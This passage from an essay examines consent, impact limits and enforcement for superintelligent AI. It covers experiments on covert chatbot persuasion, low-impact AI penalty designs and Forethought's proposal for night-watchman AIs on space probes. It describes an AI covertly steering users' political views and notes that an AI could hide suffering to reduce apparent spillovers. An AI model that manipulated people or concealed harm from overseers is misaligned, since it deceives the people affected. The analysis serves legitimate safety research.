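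Persuasion also seems to be much weaker when people haven't sat down to discuss the subject. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) reports a field experiment with 3,160 people. For eight weeks, one group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up. This shifted opinion by the equivalent of one percentage point. In another group, a single openly persuasive conversation shifted it by 21 points. A chatbot can't make its users have that conversation, so experiments that assign people to have one probably overstate the danger.

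*Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) argues that AI's impressive persuasion results in studies have not carried over to the real world. For now, people's lack of interest in being persuaded seems to limit AI persuasion fairly well. A superintelligence might be better at getting their attention. Even a shift of one percentage point among a million users would be 10,000 people, enough to decide a close election, although hardly any individual would notice an effect.

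Requests for consent are a special case because the AI raises one subject with someone who has to answer. Of the participants who initially opposed a policy, 48% supported it after talking to Hackenburg and colleagues' AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human. If an AI could win over half the objectors before they answered, a veto would protect them much less than it appears to.

Shorter messages would help. The AI normally wrote 294 words per reply, while the debaters wrote 54. When the researchers limited the AI to about the debaters' length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching, though it was still as persuasive as the best humans in the study. The number of factual claims also predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones did. It would be safer for an independent body to check the claims and put the question to people itself.

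### Suffering inside a community

Outsiders may care about what happens in a community even if it affects them only by their hearing about it. There are good reasons not to give people a veto merely because they disapprove of how others live, but those reasons are weaker when the conduct has victims.

In 1791 and 1792, about 300,000 people in Britain gave up sugar grown by enslaved people in the Caribbean, by the campaigner Thomas Clarkson's estimate. Most of them had never seen a plantation, and the case against slavery didn't depend on how they felt. Even if slavery was none of their business, as a planter could have told them, the enslaved people were the affected parties and had not agreed to it.

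If everyone who suffers inside a community has a veto, the affected-only rule can forbid an AI from causing that suffering without counting outsiders' distress. But some victims can't refuse, such as animals, young children, or digital minds designed to agree. A superintelligence might be able to run enormous numbers of these digital minds in one building. Someone outside would have to speak for them, and so would have to know they were there.

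If outsiders' distress counted as a spillover, an AI trying to reduce its effects on outsiders would have an incentive to hide suffering from them, which would do nothing for the victims. A fixed ban on cruelty, backed by inspections, would protect the victims better, but the inspections would intrude on every community, including those with nothing to hide.

### Better forecasts and cleaner methods

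As an AI gets better at prediction, it will foresee more distant effects and find more people whose agreement it needs, but better engineering can also let it choose methods that affect fewer people. A simple model shows how these two kinds of progress interact.

Suppose a dam costs the worst-affected person L dollars, the next person L/2, the third L/3, and so on. If the AI can foresee any loss of at least e dollars, the number of people it must ask is

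L / e

The table shows the result with and without a rule that ignores losses below $5.

| The AI's abilities | Largest loss (L) | Smallest loss it can foresee (e) | People to ask, no threshold | People to ask, $5 threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | $1,000 | $10 | 100 | 100 |
| Better forecasts | $1,000 | $0.10 | 10,000 | 200 |
| Better forecasts, cleaner dam | $100 | $0.10 | 1,000 | 20 |
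| Better forecasts, much cleaner dam | $10 | $0.10 | 100 | 2 |

If an AI needs agreement from everyone it foresees will lose something, however little, forecasts that are a hundred times better cancel out the effect of making a dam a hundred times cleaner. Suppose instead that it needs agreement only from people who would lose at least $5. Better forecasts then stop adding people once the AI can foresee every loss of that size, while cleaner methods keep reducing the number. A threshold would therefore let better engineering reduce the number of people who must agree in the long run, though it would not solve the problem of small losses that add up.

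The model holds the project's size fixed. A superintelligence would probably take on much larger projects, which could raise L faster than cleaner methods lowered it. Cleaner methods also cost more, although a proposer would have good reason to pay for them if that meant needing agreement from 20 people instead of 200.

Better forecasts can also turn accidental effects into deliberate ones. In 2002 the meteorologist Ross Hoffman suggested that many small, precisely chosen disturbances might one day steer a hurricane. If an AI could do this, the people on whichever coast the storm reached would have a strong claim to be asked for their agreement. But chaos limits how far ahead an AI could forecast. If errors double every day, forecasting 30 days further ahead requires measurements about a billion times more accurate. Even a superintelligence probably couldn't tell whose life a lorry journey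 today will change next year, so most chaotic effects wouldn't count in deciding whose agreement it needs.

### Limits on total impact

Researchers have also tried to design AIs that change very little, which would avoid much of the work of finding out whom they affect. In *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (2017), Stuart Armstrong and Benjamin Levinstein proposed giving an AI the score

u − μR

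Here u measures success at the task, R measures how different the world is likely to be because someone switched the AI on, and μ sets how much that difference matters. An operator could start with μ so high that the AI does nothing, then lower it gradually until the AI does something useful. R can compare probabilities rather than particular outcomes, so an AI need not be penalized for changing the weather on particular days if the probabilities of different weather stay the same.

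Armstrong and Levinstein also described how AIs of this kind could have a large effect. If an asteroid is approaching, one AI could calculate the horizontal aim of a laser and another the vertical aim. Each assumes that nobody will use the other's answer, so each expects to have almost no impact, but together they save the Earth. The same method could cause great harm, much as Parfit's torturers did.

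The next proposals focused on what an AI makes impossible. Relative reachability, which Victoria Krakovna and colleagues at DeepMind introduced in 2018, penalises an AI for making situations harder to reach than they would otherwise be. An AI that breaks a vase is penalised because it cannot restore the vase. The baseline matters here too. If the AI compares the world with how it was at the start, it has a reason to stop a person from eating sushi off a conveyor belt, because nobody can put eaten sushi back.

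Attainable utility preservation, published by Alexander Turner, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Prasad Tadepalli in 2020, gives the AI a set of extra goals that it isn't trying to achieve. The penalty for an action a in situation s is

average over all the extra goals i of | Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, do nothing) |

Qᵢ is how well the AI could pursue goal i from then on. The penalty is large if an action greatly increases or reduces what the AI could do, so the AI has a reason not to gather power or break things. Using randomly chosen goals worked in small grid worlds, and a follow-up the same year got good results in SafeLife, a more complicated game in which careless moves destroy living patterns. Later work, including that of Alamdari and Yang and their colleagues, looked at the abilities of the people around the AI instead of the AI's own.

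A low total impact is different from a local one. Suppose everyone in a village wants an AI to demolish and rebuild it, with no effect on anybody else. The affected-only rule would allow this, but an AI that minimised its total impact would refuse. Sending a stranger's medical record to their employer changes almost nothing in the world as a whole, so a limit on total impact might permit it, although it could ruin the stranger's life.

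A penalty better suited to the affected-only rule would be

R = the largest foreseeable loss to anyone who has not agreed

This would let the AI rebuild the village but not send the record. It still needs everything the earlier measures needed, including a baseline and a list of the losses that count. It would also miss harms that many AIs cause together, like the laser.

### Settlements around other stars

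Distance might instead keep some of a superintelligence's effects local. The nearest star after the Sun is more than four light years away. A settlement there couldn't divert Earth's rivers, and goods would take decades to arrive. The table compares how the five channels would work between villages and between stars.

| Channel | From one village to the next | From one star system to another |
|---|---|---|
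| Physical effects | Water, noise, heat and weather | Very little that anyone could foresee, apart from a few possible catastrophes |
| Prices and jobs | Lost sales and wages | Little, because shipping is so slow |
| Relative power | A stronger neighbour could attack | Less danger if defence is easier than attack, but a race for unclaimed stars |
| Knowledge and persuasion | Immediate | Delayed by years, but otherwise much the same |
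| Moral concern | Depends on what people learn | The same, but intervening is much harder |

Distance never completely separates people from a superintelligence's actions, because even tiny physical effects could have chaotic consequences far away. In the 1970s the physicist Michael Berry calculated that the gravity of a single electron at the edge of the observable universe would make the paths of air molecules on Earth unpredictable after about 50 collisions. No one could foresee the results, so such effects wouldn't give anyone a claim to be asked.

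In *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026), Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, examines which foreseeable harms would remain. The paper assumes that people have spread through space and built many kinds of society. Even if each star system can defend itself against conquest, one reckless system could harm the others in three ways.

The first is a race to expand. If anyone may keep whatever they can grab and defend, settlers have a reason to launch as many probes as possible, as fast as possible. They might burn much of the energy of each star they reach to get to the next one sooner. This could waste resources that others would have used better, and favour societies that care only about acquiring more. Forethought doesn't know how much energy such a race could waste.

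The second is a catastrophe that spreads across space. Some physicists think the universe may be in an unstable state called a false vacuum. If so, an experiment might trigger a collapse that destroys everything in a bubble expanding at the speed of light. Nobody outside would get a warning, because no signal could travel faster than the bubble. The laws of physics may well rule this out, but if they don't, nobody could punish the culprit afterwards.

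The third is suffering many orders of magnitude worse than that of today's factory farming. Defences that protect a peaceful settlement from invasion would also stop outsiders from rescuing the victims of a cruel one.

Forethought argues that if billions of galaxies each contain millions of settled star systems, even a tiny chance of disaster in each system makes some disasters practically certain. If a million billion systems each had a one-in-a-billion chance of disaster, about a million of them would suffer one.

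Punishing offenders is also too slow. News that someone had conquered a galaxy might take millions of years to reach the next one, whose inhabitants might prefer to strengthen their own defences and stay out of it. Contracts are hard to enforce for the same reason. In one of Forethought's examples, Earl on Earth agrees to use some of his resources in a way that Andy, in the Andromeda galaxy, thinks valuable, and Andy agrees to run digital copies of Earl in return. If Andy cheats, Earl finds out only after keeping his side for two million years.

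### A night-watchman on every probe

Forethought's solution develops a passing suggestion in *AI 2040*, a scenario by the AI Futures Project. Every probe that leaves the solar system would carry a night-watchman AI, which would stay permanently more powerful than anyone in the colony the probe founds. Because it would be on the spot, it could stop violations before they happened. Its duties would be these:

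- It watches large-scale industry and the creation of new superintelligences, so that nobody can overpower it.
- It audits how the colony uses computing power and other resources, and stops anything on a short list of prohibited activities.
- It lets a probe leave only if the probe carries another night-watchman and obeys the rules against racing.
- It enforces contracts with other star systems if the parties ask it to.
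- It may collect taxes for projects that benefit everyone, such as scientific research or defence against aliens.
- It accepts changes to its rules from a legitimate authority, such as a vote of everyone, and shares news of any newly discovered way to destroy the universe.

Otherwise, the colonists would govern themselves. Forethought would delay the first probes until people had thought carefully about the rules, and perhaps until technology had nearly stopped advancing, so that the night-watchmen would know which dangers to look for.

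One of the plan's three main drawbacks is lock-in, meaning that a bad choice could become permanent. Rules that are too broad and too hard to change could block moral progress for as long as the night-watchmen last, but if the rules are too narrow or too easy to change, someone will find a way around them. Distance makes this worse because the Milky Way is about 100,000 light years across. A vote of all its inhabitants would take tens of thousands of years to count, and correcting a mistake would take at least as long again.

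Another drawback of making all the night-watchmen identical is that a single flaw could affect every colony at once. Using different designs would avoid this but make it more likely that at least one has a flaw. If each design has a 1% chance of a serious flaw, using one design means a 1% chance that every colony has a faulty night-watchman, while using ten independent designs means about a 9.6% chance that at least one is faulty. One design is safer if a single failure could destroy the universe. But if a faulty night-watchman would only oppress its own colony, ten designs are better, because they make it extremely unlikely that all the colonies suffer together.

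The third drawback is surveillance. A night-watchman might have to monitor every large industrial site in its star system, and some people would think this made their future less free and so less valuable. Forethought suggests matching the scrutiny to the danger, so the night-watchman would have to catch any attempt to destroy the universe but could miss a few tax evaders.

It also suggests that the night-watchmen could switch themselves off once the expansion of the universe has carried galaxies too far apart to affect one another. Most people who will ever live might live after that point. But then nobody would be left to prevent extreme suffering inside a galaxy.

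Forethought wouldn't trust any present government with this much surveillance. It expects that people will eventually be able to build AI systems that provably do only a narrowly specified job, and would probably oppose the plan if that turns out to be impossible. The plan depends mostly on this condition. But even a proof that a night-watchman follows its rules wouldn't show that the rules were right, and "astronomical suffering" is much harder to define precisely than the launch of a probe.

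The plan also goes beyond preventing spillovers. Racing and vacuum decay take something from people elsewhere, but cruelty inside a distant colony may affect outsiders only by distressing them. Forethought lists all three as harms to the rest of the community of star systems. It would be simpler to say that the victims have a claim of their own, and the night-watchman enforces it because nobody else can get there in time.

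### What distance can't do

Physics guarantees complete separation only between places so far apart that light can no longer travel between them, and most galaxies won't be that far from ours for a very long time. Smaller distances weaken physical effects and trade, but they do little against dangerous knowledge, a catastrophe that travels at the speed of light, or cruelty that nobody nearby will stop. Communities on Earth share one atmosphere and one economy, so distance helps them less. Chaos gives them some help because, although it spreads an action's effects everywhere, it also makes it hard to predict who will gain and who will lose.

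Requiring agreement only from the people affected is enough for much of what people would ask of an AI. If an AI retiles a kitchen, the foreseeable effects hardly extend beyond the household and perhaps the neighbours who hear the drill. Ordinary building rules and a sensible threshold for what counts as being affected can keep that group small.

A superintelligence's larger projects would stay local only if someone enforced limits on heat, dangerous research, military advantage and the treatment of those who can't refuse. The enforcer would have to be stronger than any AI that might break those limits. The affected-only rule would require nearly everyone to agree to such an enforcer, as it would for Neyman's night-watchman. The people who board Forethought's probes could accept a night-watchman as a condition of leaving, but their descendants would be born under one they had never agreed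 to and could not remove.
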